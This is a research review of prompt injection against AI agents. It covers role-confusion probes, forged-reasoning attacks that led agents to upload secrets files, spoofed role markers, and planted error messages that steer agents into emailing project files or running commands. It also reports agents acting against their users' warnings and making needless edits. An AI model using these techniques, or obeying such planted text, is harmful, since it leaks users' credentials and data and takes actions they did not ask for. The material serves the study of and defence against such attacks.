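Real conversations are poor training data for a classifier of role labels, because role and style go together in them. Text with a user label usually reads like a question or a request, so the classifier might learn to recognise requests instead of labels. The researchers therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text, made five copies of each and gave each copy a different label: system text, user text, the model's private reasoning, the model's answer or tool output. All five copies have the same words, so only the labels can explain a consistent difference in the model's hidden states.

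They then trained a linear classifier on the hidden states, leaving out those of the labels themselves. For each role, the classifier multiplies every number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then converts the sums into probabilities that total 100%. This classifier is the role probe, and the Userness of a token is the probability it gives to the user role:

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

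Toolness and the other scores work the same way. The score for the model's own reasoning is called "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual term for the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes. With correct labels, the tokens of the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%. The average was 83% without any labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. The researchers had trained the probe only on labels, yet it responded to the style of the reasoning when the labels were missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing.

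Their next test was closer to an attack on an agent. They put 200 conversations between people and chatbots inside tool labels. If labels determined the role, the Userness of the text people wrote should have fallen to almost zero.

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
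| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The wrong label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points, leaving it between about 76% and 88%. These percentages are the probe's probabilities, not the model's own confidence. The probe has to divide 100% among its roles even when the text is unlike anything it was trained on. The text in this test also came from people chatting with an assistant, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would represent a log file.

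### From the probe to attacks

A high score matters only if it goes along with obedience. Ye and colleagues gave agents a command line and asked them to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a hidden instruction to upload a file of secrets. They counted any attempt to upload the file as a successful attack. The plain instruction succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on every other model.

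The researchers then added a paragraph that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was allowed. Success rose to between 56% and 70%. A model normally acts on its own conclusions without re-examining them, so it may trust text that it mistakes for its own reasoning even more than text that it mistakes for the user's. In the example they print, the agent uploaded the file even though the user had warned it about malicious commands in the page. This may help explain why warnings about untrusted data failed in Tenet's tests, since such a warning can't protect an agent from text that it doesn't treat as outside data.

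Two further tests used a chatbot and a standard set of harmful requests. In the first, another model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and the attack's average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In the second, the researchers replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, and the success rate barely changed (60% against 63%). Style mattered far more than the quality of the argument, so persuasion is a poor explanation for this attack.

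A rewrite changes many things at once, so it could have weakened the argument by accident. Smaller edits make this less likely. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one two-word phrase typical of the model's reasoning lowered success from 61% to 42%, and changing only the sentence structure lowered it to 26%.

Users have no common style to imitate, so for ordinary injections the researchers varied the frame around a fixed command. Some frames explicitly labeled the command as the user's, while others labeled it as a tool's or gave no source. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts with 212 frames on gpt-oss-20b and grouped them by the Userness of the command. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. Userness still predicted success after they accounted for the role stated in each frame.

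That experiment used one fairly small model. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to two newer models and measured resemblance to system text instead. They report how well each score separates injections from harmless text as an AUROC, the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random harmless text. An uninformative score would get 0.5. The role score reached 0.82 and 0.80 for successful attacks, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed ones. This supports the link between confusion and success, but the shift of the model's attention away from the user's instruction separated successful attacks from harmless text better, at 0.95 and 0.89.

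### Perceiving a role and memorising an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can perceive that the text has the tool role and ignore any command in it, however the attacker words it, or it can recognise the command as a type of attack from its training. Both produce the same refusal when the attack is familiar, so distinguishing them requires a new type of attack, which only a model that perceives the role would resist.

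By this standard, Ye and colleagues conclude that models rely on memory. The models that almost always ignored the plain instruction followed it when forged reasoning accompanied it. They also point to models that score almost perfectly on benchmarks but that skilled human attackers can defeat almost every time.

Ye and colleagues argue that memorised defences also have a drawback. If a model learns to distrust reasoning-like text but can't tell whose reasoning it is, it must also distrust its own. In a later write-up, they report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, and that they seem to do so by distrusting all reasoning-like text, including their own.

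Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, show why a model might never learn to perceive roles properly. A simple and reliable method is to look back to the most recent role marker, since only the software that assembles the prompt can insert a genuine one. But in ordinary training data, the markers, layout and wording all indicate the same speaker, so a model that relies on wording gets the right answer and training doesn't correct it.

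They tested this by asking models whether a given passage came from a tool. Misleading wording hardly ever caused Gemini 3.6 Flash to answer wrongly, but it failed when the text contained imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording than with imitation markers. Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs labels therefore describes some models better than others.

Attacks that imitated both the wording and the markers of a user's message were very effective. Edelman and colleagues compared how often a model carried out a harmful task when the user asked for it and when the same request arrived in tool output. This separates confusion about the speaker from unwillingness to do the task. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the users' requests and 29.7% of the planted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better, complying with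 34.8% of the users' requests and 22.0% of the planted ones. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into the tool output, but some real tools would filter them.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist each kind of imitation separately. The model learned to resist new examples of the kind it was trained on, but training against imitation markers gave no protection against misleading wording. Training against misleading wording helped only slightly against imitation markers. These results are consistent with models memorising attacks rather than learning to perceive roles.

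The choice between perception and memory leaves out a third way a model could resist, which is to notice that an instruction does nothing for the user's request. An agent asked for a summary has no need to upload a file, and it can work this out without having seen the attack before or having a clear idea of who wrote the instruction. Ye and colleagues object that such a defence moves control from the user to the model's judgement. This is a fair objection to a model that second-guesses its user, but it has less force for a coding agent, which has to judge the advice in tool output anyway.

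### Whether confusion is the cause

Owain Mogford, a professional tester of AI security, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and got results in the same direction as the originals. Mogford noted that the probe could predict obedience without measuring its cause, just as a thermometer predicts who is ill. To look for a cause, Mogford then changed the model's hidden states directly, without changing the text.

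Pushing the hidden states along the probe's reasoning direction had little effect on whether the attack succeeded. Pushing them along a direction built specifically to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak to detect anything. A stronger method replaced the hidden states of the forged reasoning with those of its plain rewrite. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford concluded that neither method could settle the question. The tests used only 16 harmful questions.

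*Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of conflicts between roles, reports a similar problem. Steering made the model comply more with whichever instruction it already seemed to favour, regardless of which role gave it, and even random steering increased compliance.

One of the role confusion paper's authors replied to Mogford that the causal claim never depended on the probe's direction. It rests on the experiment with 212 frames, which varied only the frame around a fixed command. The author argued that anything that tracks real role labels, responds to false claims about role and affects obedience must be the model's sense of role or part of it. This argument holds only if the frames affect obedience through role alone. A frame that presents the command as an entry in a data record may also make it look like data to store rather than an instruction to follow, whoever wrote it. The experiment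 is good evidence that forgeable claims about the speaker affect obedience, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of confusion about the speaker.

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with direct changes, though it studied a slightly different distinction. Its prompts contained the same command either as something to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. A classifier could tell the two apart from the hidden states with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training the classifier. Editing the hidden states of Qwen-2.5-7B along this distinction lowered attack success from 46% to 26% in a controlled test, without making the model worse at its real tasks. The model's distinction between instructions and data therefore seems to affect what it does. But every command in the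 classifier's prompts arrived in a user message, so the study doesn't show that mistaking a tool for the user has the same effect.

### Whether models represent provenance at all

The view that models mistake who is speaking assumes that they have some representation of the speaker. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, looked for one and found no good evidence for it. In an October correction, Leong says that nobody should cite the original August 2026 version for its headline results, so the figures here come from the correction.

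Leong trained probes on four open models to tell whether text came from the system, the user, a retrieved document or the model's stored memory. The probes were 97.5–100% accurate, but they had apparently learned to recognise formatting, so this is not strong evidence that models keep track of provenance. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and separators. It was also already close to its maximum at the earliest layer, where a model has hardly begun to combine information.

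A stricter test on two of the models varied the source independently of the grammar, while holding the formatting constant or balancing it. The probes still distinguished user text from retrieved text almost perfectly. But they also distinguished two phrasings that attributed an instruction to the same source, which suggests they were responding to the wording of the attribution. Probes trained on first-person phrasing did no better than chance on third-person phrasing, and vice versa. Under rules Leong had set in advance, these results ended the test inconclusively. They don't show that models lack an abstract representation of provenance.

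Ye and colleagues' probes avoid part of this problem because they were trained on identical words under different labels, with no attribution phrases to pick up. Both papers report that surface wording strongly affects what a probe detects. But Ye and colleagues take a high Userness score to mean that the model perceives the user speaking, while Leong's controls show that a probe can easily score well by responding to something simpler.

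Leong also examined how models describe suspicious text. The original paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected a forged claim of authority in 98.7% of trials and called a file-deletion tool in 99.3%, which would mean that it recognized the forgery and obeyed anyway. But the detection figure came from a keyword search. When Leong repeated the experiment and had two other models read the full answers, at most 1 of 150 treated the claim as forged. Most of the rest repeated the question's wording to say that nothing was wrong.

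In a new run on ten models, Leong asked them to analyse the record before acting. They called the deletion tool in 509 of 3,000 trials, and the answer also expressed doubt in only 25 of those cases. Doubt and restraint therefore usually went together, but the doubt may not have caused the restraint. With one version of the request to reflect, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted in 6. With a longer version that ended by telling it to proceed, it expressed no doubt and deleted every time. The instruction could have changed both what the model said and what it did. The request to reflect also prompted some of the doubt, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 called even a harmless maintenance note suspicious in all 150 trials.

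### When the system prompt loses

Role labels also fail where no attacker is involved. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on simple writing tasks with contradictory requirements. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user's message for fewer than five. Given only one requirement, the models met it 75–91% of the time. When two conflicted, they followed the one in the system message in only 10–46% of cases on average, and they seldom mentioned the conflict. The larger GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini.

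These models are old, and the study tested conflicts between system and user messages, not between user messages and tool output. Its results also fit several explanations. A model might misidentify which text came from the system, or it might identify that text correctly but not give it priority. Geng and colleagues also found that models strongly favored some requirements over others, whichever message contained them.

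Ye and colleagues looked for signs of misperception in 160 of these conflicts. On gpt-oss-20b, how closely a prompt resembled system text relative to user text predicted whether the model would follow the user's requirement, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. Role confusion could explain some of the failures, but an AUROC of 0.74 is low enough that other causes could explain many of them.

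Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated some of those causes by keeping each instruction's text fixed and changing how it reached the model. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first one 72–95% of the time. In tasks about choosing tools and writing files, models followed a policy less often when it was in the real system message than when it was in a user message with a plain-text heading. This was true of all 14 open models, with and without step-by-step reasoning where it could be switched off. Position and wording can evidently matter more than the official role. Laddha and colleagues also report that Geng and colleagues found phrases such as "CEO requires" more influential than the system role, which fits the first view at least as well as the second.

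### Error messages that sound like error messages

Role confusion explains an attack by a mismatch between a text's label and its style. A planted error report has no obvious mismatch, because it is labeled as tool output and reads like tool output. A model that relied on style alone would still assign it to the right role. Ye and colleagues' data suggest that this should protect the agent. Frames that presented the command as tool output were among the lowest in Userness, and attacks that used them succeeded less often. Yet Tenet's fake reports apparently worked in most trials.

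Supporters of role confusion could answer that an error report can mislead a model even if only part of it sounds like the user. Ye and colleagues measured only the tokens of the command, and an instruction to run something may sound like a user even inside a technical report. In their attacks on web-page summaries, the planted request scored 51% on Userness and 32.5% on Toolness, so a model can represent one part of a tool's output differently from the rest.

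A diagnosis might also pass for the model's own reasoning. This would make it possible to measure what Sternberg conjectured, that agents treat the planted fix as the result of their own investigation. But forged reasoning worked because it copied a peculiar, clipped style. When it was rewritten in normal prose, it scored only 29% on CoTness and mostly failed. Advice written like product documentation is probably closer to the rewritten version.

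The experiments also gave the agent a different kind of task from the one in the Sentry case. An agent summarising a web page has no reason to upload secrets unless it believes its user wants this, so the attack has to confuse the agent about who is speaking. That confusion isn't necessary when the agent is fixing an error, because running a suggested fix already looks like part of the user's request.

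Some of Leong's results suggest that models act on text that contains no order. When the stored memory held a maintenance note with no request in it, GPT-4.1-mini called the deletion tool in 84 of 150 trials and GPT-4.1-nano in 79. The other eight models never did, so this may be a weakness of small, older models. All ten acted on a colleague's casual request that claimed no authority, but such a request reads much like a user's message, so role confusion could explain that result.

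Laddha and colleagues tested instructions that arrived in a tool result and also stated that they came from a tool. Most of the Qwen models followed the user's conflicting instruction in only about 53–79% of the decided cases. A model can therefore follow a tool's instruction even when both the label and the text identify it as coming from a tool. However, the instructions were still short commands, which may sound like a user's despite the heading above them.

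Edelman and colleagues built a probe as a defence. It detects text imitating another role with very few false alarms, but they acknowledge that it can't detect an injection that imitates no role. A fix planted in an ordinary error report may well be such an injection. Researchers could check by measuring the fix's Userness and CoTness and then recording whether the agent runs it. If agents run fixes that score low on both, confusion about the speaker can't be the reason.

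## Third view: acting on error messages is the agent's job

A planted fix can work even when it reads like any other error report. On the third view, this is because the agent correctly identifies the text as tool output, treats it as evidence about a fault, and takes the step that would normally repair that fault. The agent is wrong only about the facts, because a stranger made up the report, and a careful programmer could make the same mistake. If this view is right, whether an agent follows a message should depend mostly on whether the advice would plausibly get the job done, and much less on how official or urgent it sounds.

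### Why models receive error text

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately chose to have errors sent to the model. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that became part of the standard, explains why with the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. When a user gave only a day and a month, Cursor typically sent a date in 2024. The software around the model caught the resulting error, so the model received no explanation of what was wrong and made the same call three times.

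Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 version of the specification, therefore separates errors that a model can probably fix from those it probably can't. An invalid date is a "tool execution error", which the specification calls "actionable feedback" for correcting and retrying the call. It recommends that the software pass these errors to the model. A call to a tool that doesn't exist is a "protocol error", which the software may withhold from the model.

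Tool authors get more specific advice, which amounts to writing error messages for models to obey. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript programmers, recommends putting a recovery hint in the error text because "it is the only thing the model has to work with". In its example, a model asks for a note that doesn't exist, the error lists the notes that do, and the model picks one of them. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* asks for "specific and actionable improvements" instead of opaque error codes, and suggests writing error text as carefully as a prompt.

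The specification also requires servers to sanitise tool output and recommends that clients validate results before the model sees them, but neither check can reliably distinguish a genuine recovery hint from a planted one. The TypeScript toolkit passes the message of any exception (a program's signal that something failed) to the model as error text. If a program copies a stranger's input into that message, the model will read it.

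The fake Sentry reports would normally arrive as ordinary output, not as MCP errors, because fetching a report from Sentry is a successful call. The guidance on actionable errors therefore doesn't strictly cover them, but there is no obvious reason why a model that has learned to use error text would treat a report about an error differently.

### How much repair depends on the message

Coding agents see errors constantly and cause many of them. *Trellis* (2026) studied errors from the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. It found that when three open models produced a final patch, 24–37% of their attempts had introduced at least one compiler error.

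To measure how much the message helps, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, took ten working programs in a small teaching language and made six broken versions of each. Every version contained one type error, such as a list where a number belongs. An agent tried to repair each version with one of four kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
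|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% |
| The two conflicting types, usually without a location | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| The types and where the conflict came to light | 47.8% | 94.2% |
| The types and all the code involved in the conflict | 52.8% | 95.7% |

More detailed error messages helped the smaller model considerably, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had little room to improve on programs this simple. When the smaller model repaired a program, it usually did so on the first edit, which suggests that a detailed message leads to a better first guess.

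Error messages can mislead an agent even when no one has tampered with them. In 21 of the 60 broken programs, the location in the message was not the line with the mistake. For one program, the smaller model fixed the bug in nine of ten runs when the message gave mainly the conflicting types, but in only one of ten when the message also gave a location, even though the prompt warned that the bug might be elsewhere. Ten runs of one program are weak evidence, but the result suggests that a general warning may not stop an agent from acting on a specific location.

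Bug reports often contain a suggested fix, and agents benefit from it. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed different kinds of information from 65 complete reports. Without the suggested fixes, the odds of a successful repair fell by about a third (odds ratio 0.65, p = 0.027), which would turn a success rate of 50% into about 39%. Removing the bug's location had a smaller effect that could be chance (odds ratio 0.78, p = 0.203). The study concludes that suggested fixes are the most actionable information for agents, although these two estimates are too close to rank with confidence. This finding makes it harder to argue that agents should ignore advice in bug reports, even though the suggested fix is also the part an attacker would most like to write. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) similarly reports that compilers helped most when the model could translate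 the error message into a specific action.

Training can reinforce the habit of acting on error messages. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior, to agents that fix compilation errors. If every error message in such training is genuine, an agent loses no reward by trusting them all, so it never has to learn when trust is a mistake. This is inferred from the incentives, and testing it would require training some agents with a share of false error messages and comparing them with agents trained only on genuine ones.

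*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) found that agents also act on reports when no action is needed. When agents received reports of bugs that someone had already fixed, they made unnecessary edits in 35–65% of cases, even though they could run the code and read the project's history, which included the fix. They could do these checks when the prompt explicitly told them to, and such prompts did not make them worse at repairing real bugs. So some of what looks like competence is a tendency to act whenever a report implies that something needs doing.

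### Advice the agent cannot follow

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied error messages that give honest advice but were written for human developers, not agents. Many MCP servers, the programs that supply an agent's tools, pass on error messages from services built for developers. A developer can open a terminal or sign in on a web page, but an agent in a chat application may only be able to call the server's tools.

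Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers. Of these messages, 949 included a next step for the caller, and 477 of those steps were right only under conditions the server couldn't detect, such as which tools or permissions the caller had. For credential errors, 62 of 67 steps called for a terminal command, a configuration change or a web page. Codex agents labelled the messages, so the counts are approximate.

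For the experiment, they used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated services such as a ticket system. They replayed each task up to a chosen tool call, made the call fail, and saved the state of the simulation. The agent then received one of six error texts and continued from that state. There were 168 scenarios, 24 for each of seven types of failure. Five OpenAI models ran every combination of scenario and error text three times, for 15,120 trials. A trial counted as a recovery only if every simulated service ended in the correct state. The agents had no terminal, browser or clock.

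In the expired-credentials scenarios, the agent had logged in earlier but the session was gone. To recover, it had to log in again with the same credentials and repeat the call. Some agents saw only the cause of the error, for example that no authenticated session existed. Others saw the cause followed by "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth", a terminal command they couldn't run. The rest saw the cause followed by the name of the login tool they already had.

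| Model | Cause alone | Cause and terminal command | Cause and login tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 57% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 57% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 6% | 75% |
| Mean | 82% | 45% | 84% |

One sentence suggesting a step the agent could not take nearly halved the recovery rate. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model in the test, failed to make the repair in 68 of 72 trials. In 48 of those, its final message left the repair to the user, for example by asking the user to sign in, although it had the login tool. Xu and Wu use "literal compliance" to describe an agent that cannot carry out a suggested step and gives up a repair its own tools could make.

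This exact situation is uncommon so far. In the survey, only 12 of the 62 out-of-reach steps on credential errors came from a server that also offered a tool for the repair. More importantly, a coding agent, unlike these agents, usually has a terminal. The same sentence might lead it to run the command instead of stopping, but Xu and Wu didn't test that.

### Facts can steer an agent without any instruction

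The results for all seven failure types show when the text mattered. The figures are recovery rates in percent, averaged over the five models.

| Error text | Wrong format | Missing field | Wrong tool | Missing resource | Expired credentials | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 83 | 86 | 80 | 98 | 61 | 0 | 59 |
| Cause alone | 79 | 88 | 81 | 98 | 82 | 0 | 5 |
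| Correct step, first wording | 82 | 88 | 82 | 97 | 84 | 28 | 6 |
| Correct step, second wording | 82 | 88 | 81 | 97 | 84 | 53 | 88 |
| Wrong step, available tool | 81 | 87 | 81 | 99 | 81 | 0 | 66 |
| Step out of reach | 81 | 86 | 81 | 98 | 45 | 0 | 8 |

In the first four columns, the agent could see the mistake in its own call, such as "40 gallons" where the tool expected a number. The error text made almost no difference in these cases, even when its advice was wrong. In the last three columns, the call was fine and the problem was in the service, so the agent had to rely on the message. This is good evidence for the third view. If the agent deferred to error messages in general, bad advice should have hurt its performance in every column, not only where it needed the message to fill a gap in its knowledge.

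The strangest result involved rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time. When the message was only "Operation failed.", 59% of trials recovered, because agents often tried again. Only 5% recovered when the message gave the true cause. The rate-limit message contained no instruction, but stopping is a sensible response to being told that there were too many requests. The simulation exaggerated the harm of stopping, because it enforced no wait and an immediate retry always worked.

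GitHub's real advice, "Wait before retrying," left recovery at 6%. The cause alone had already stopped the agents, and the advice only failed to restart them, though Xu and Wu present the result as a failure of the advice. Naming the call to repeat, as in "Wait a few seconds and call place_order again," raised recovery to 88%.

For security, the effect of stating only the cause of an error may matter more than the effect of the advice. Under the instruction hierarchy, a model should treat tool output as information, and these agents changed course because of information. A false statement of the cause could presumably redirect an agent just as well, without containing an order that the agent could refuse.

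Wrong advice did little damage when the agent could act on it. In one expired-credentials scenario, an agent trying to create a ticket saw "Call close_ticket first", which could not have helped. Across the expired-credentials scenarios, agents recovered 81% of the time, almost the same as when the message gave only the cause. Xu and Wu report that agents carried out steps that named one of their tools, so many probably tried the wrong tool and then logged in anyway. The service may also have rejected the wrong call because the agent had no session. On rate limits, the wrong step raised recovery to 66%, apparently because it kept the agent working and the agent then repeated the failed call.

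These agents coped well with bad advice that they could recover from. But running a planted command once may be enough to give away a developer's credentials, and an agent that then fixed the real bug would still count as recovered.

### Deleting the next step

Xu and Wu also tried removing the advice before the agent read it. They gave GPT-6 Luna a short prompt to delete every sentence about what to do next and keep those about what went wrong. It left the full cause and nothing else in all 96 test messages. For messages with the terminal command, recovery rose from 45% to 82%. Deleting correct steps from messages about expired credentials did no measurable harm. Filtering all 949 survey messages that included a next step cost nine US cents.

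The survey messages separated the cause from the step less clearly than the test messages did. In about a fifth of them, the two were too closely tied for the filter to separate. Among the other 764, the filter removed the step from 752 but left the rest of the message unchanged in only 548. The filter can also delete information the agent needs. When a permission was missing, no agent recovered if the message gave only the cause, but agents recovered in 53% of trials when it named the login tool.

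All of these messages were honest, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work as a defence. The filter would probably catch a plain order to run a command, but it would leave in place a false claim that a package is missing, since that contains no next step.

### Whether better instruction following makes the problem worse

The terminal command lowered GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's by 35, GPT-6 Sol's by 39 and GPT-6 Astra's by 69. Xu and Wu conclude that such advice hurts the most capable models most. The 51-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 29 to 72) is far too large to be chance. But all five models come from one company, and much of the trend depends on GPT-6 Astra. The small GPT-6 Luna lost 26 points, more than the older GPT-5.5, so a model's generation may matter as well as its capability.

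The vendors' descriptions fit the trend. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than earlier models and can be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads. OpenAI strongly recommends that developers check those files. Provencher, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the model takes boundaries seriously and may stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions written for older models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work.

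These statements concern text that developers write for their own agents, and they support two explanations of GPT-6 Astra's result. The model may take a suggested step too literally, or it may stop out of caution because it takes a login command as a sign that the user has to authorise access. General hesitancy can't fully explain the result, because when the error message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra gave up in 25% of trials, about as often as GPT-5.5 (24%).

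A literal-minded agent with a terminal would be more likely to run a planted command, while a cautious one would be more likely to ask first. Giving GPT-6 Astra a terminal and repeating the test would help show which it is. Xu and Wu cite two other 2026 studies that point towards literalness. In one, larger models were more easily led astray by harmless sentences that resembled instructions. In the other, the most capable models most reliably followed instructions planted in tool descriptions. However, a model has more reason to obey a tool's description, which is meant to explain how to use the tool, than an error report.

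Stronger instruction following could also help, since a system prompt that warns against outside commands is an instruction too, but only if the model gives more weight to the right source. Discouragingly, when Edelman and colleagues compared two Claude models, the newer one distinguished less between a user's request and a planted copy of it.

Developers can prompt an agent to act more readily or to check more carefully first. OpenAI offers a prompt for more autonomous work that includes the instruction to "bias towards action", with an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible steps. Another of its prompts discourages unrequested warnings about hypothetical risks. Anthropic suggests telling the model to check that the evidence supports a system-changing command before running it, because "a signal that pattern-matches to a known failure may have a different cause". Anthropic wrote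 this to prevent unrequested actions rather than attacks, but the agents in the Sentry case needed to make the same check. Neither company reports how its prompts affect an agent that encounters a fix planted by an attacker.

### Steps that have nothing to do with the task

The third view best explains cases where the planted step looks like a repair. It is harder to square with Ye and colleagues' web page tests, in which some agents uploaded secrets although nothing was broken. In their chatbot tests, absurd justifications also worked about as well as plausible ones, which is hard to explain if the model was weighing whether the advice made sense.

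Even Xu and Wu's results don't fit this view perfectly. The terminal command that stopped so many agents signs a user in to a Reddit tool, but one of the scenarios involved a ticket system. A competent engineer would have noticed the mismatch and looked for another way to log in. Agents also apparently tried steps such as closing a ticket, which wouldn't restore a lost session.

A defender of the view could reply that advice in error messages is nearly always relevant, so agents have learned to follow it without checking. This resembles the explanation that people fall for phishing out of habit. The reply is plausible, but the defender would have to drop the claim that agents follow planted advice because they have judged it sensible. The reply also doesn't explain what makes text familiar enough to trigger the habit, which could be its wording, its apparent source or the fact that it arrives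 as an error.

Researchers could test whether an agent judges advice or follows it out of habit by putting the same harmless command in two error reports, one describing a failure that the command would fix and one describing an unrelated failure. An agent that judges the advice should run the command much less often in the second case, while an agent acting from habit should run it about equally often in both.

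## Does an error message carry more weight than other text?

The three views lead to different predictions about error messages. If models learned deference from people, an error may carry more weight because it seems to come from a system in charge of the task. If models judge who is speaking by how text sounds, the error format should add little weight, since an error report doesn't sound like a user. If acting on errors is part of the agent's job, an error should matter most when it blocks the task and least when the agent can work around it.

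In *VATS*, Patel and Pai (2026) tried to isolate the effect of errors. They propose that error messages have implicit authority, meaning that a model obeys text more readily because it arrives as an error. They suggest that an error puts the model into a "corrective reasoning mode", in which it looks for the next recovery step and skips its usual checks. They call this mode speculative but conclude that their results support implicit authority.

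### The VATS experiment

Patel and Pai built a developer's assistant with five tools, for searching code, reading files, sending email, making web requests and logging in. The assistant had to search a project's code, and the attacker controlled what the search tool returned. The attacker planted an instruction to email a list of the project's files to an outside address. The system prompt contained no security warning. It included an instruction to use judgement when a call failed, and it allowed the assistant to retry, try something else or ask the user.

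For comparison, three messages put the instruction in a note attached to successful search results. The first error message reported that the login had expired and presented the email as a step to take before trying again. The researchers then wrote variants of this error message, kept the three that worked best and varied those again. Each model saw about 40 error messages in all.

| Model | Successful results (3 messages) | First error message | All error messages |
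|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 67% | 0% | 65% |
| Average | 16.7% | 50% | 46% |

Average compliance was 16.7% when the search succeeded and 50% with the first error message. After one round of changes, at least one error message worked on each model. The researchers conclude that errors triple the success rate of ordinary indirect prompt injection and can raise it to 100%.

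### Problems with the comparison

The 50% means that two of the four models obeyed the first error message. Qwen3-Coder's results contradict the hypothesis, because it obeyed two of the three ordinary messages and refused the error message. The published rates are consistent with scoring one reply from each model to each message. If the researchers ran the test that way, the rate tripled from 2 successes in 12 to 2 in 4, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24 on Fisher's exact test).

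The full set of error messages adds data on errors but not on how they compare with ordinary messages. The results for GLM-5.1 best support implicit authority, since it obeyed 26 of 39 error messages and none of the three ordinary ones. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is much weaker, because a model that obeyed 23% of ordinary messages would still refuse three in a row almost half the time. Qwen3-Coder obeyed error messages and ordinary messages at nearly the same rate, even though the search favoured errors that had already worked.

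The 100% figure has a similar problem. The researchers searched for the error that worked best on each model but not for the best ordinary message in a successful result. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that GPT-4o never followed one type of planted instruction in its plain wording but followed two reworded versions every time. So a search among successful results might also have found a message that worked on each of the four models.

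The wording differed too, although Patel and Pai describe the instructions as identical. In the ordinary message they print, the instruction is a note to send the search results somewhere for indexing, which has nothing to do with what the user wanted. Under the error's instructions, the agent must send a list of files before retrying the search. An agent trying to finish the search therefore has a reason to obey only the error.

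Patel and Pai also recorded whether a model flagged the instruction as suspicious. No model flagged any of the ordinary messages, and the three models that never obeyed these messages apparently ignored them without judging them dangerous. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern. In failed attacks where GPT-5.4 read the planted instruction, it ignored the instruction in 66.8% of cases and explicitly rejected it in 33.2%.

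The models showed no scepticism towards the ordinary messages, which undermines the idea that errors work by removing scepticism. The error may simply have made the instruction relevant. GPT-5.5 also flagged as suspicious about half of the error messages it saw, including four of the nine it obeyed.

In an appendix, Patel and Pai compare the written reasoning of two models when the same instruction arrived as structured error data and as plain text. GLM-5.1 described the instruction as a required step in 53% of its traces for the structured errors and in none for the plain text. However, the excerpts suggest that the plain text was still an error message. GLM-5.1 refers to "the error message" in one excerpt, and Gemini quotes a notice about a rate limit in another. The comparison seems to test the effect of an error's format, not the effect of presenting an instruction as an error. The researchers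 also chose instructions that had already worked as structured errors on at least one model, which favours that format.

### Position, authority and urgency in the error

The search varied six features of the error message: the fault it reported, the phrasing of the instruction, signs of authority, the instruction's position, technical names and urgency. A seventh kind of change reworded the message without changing those features.

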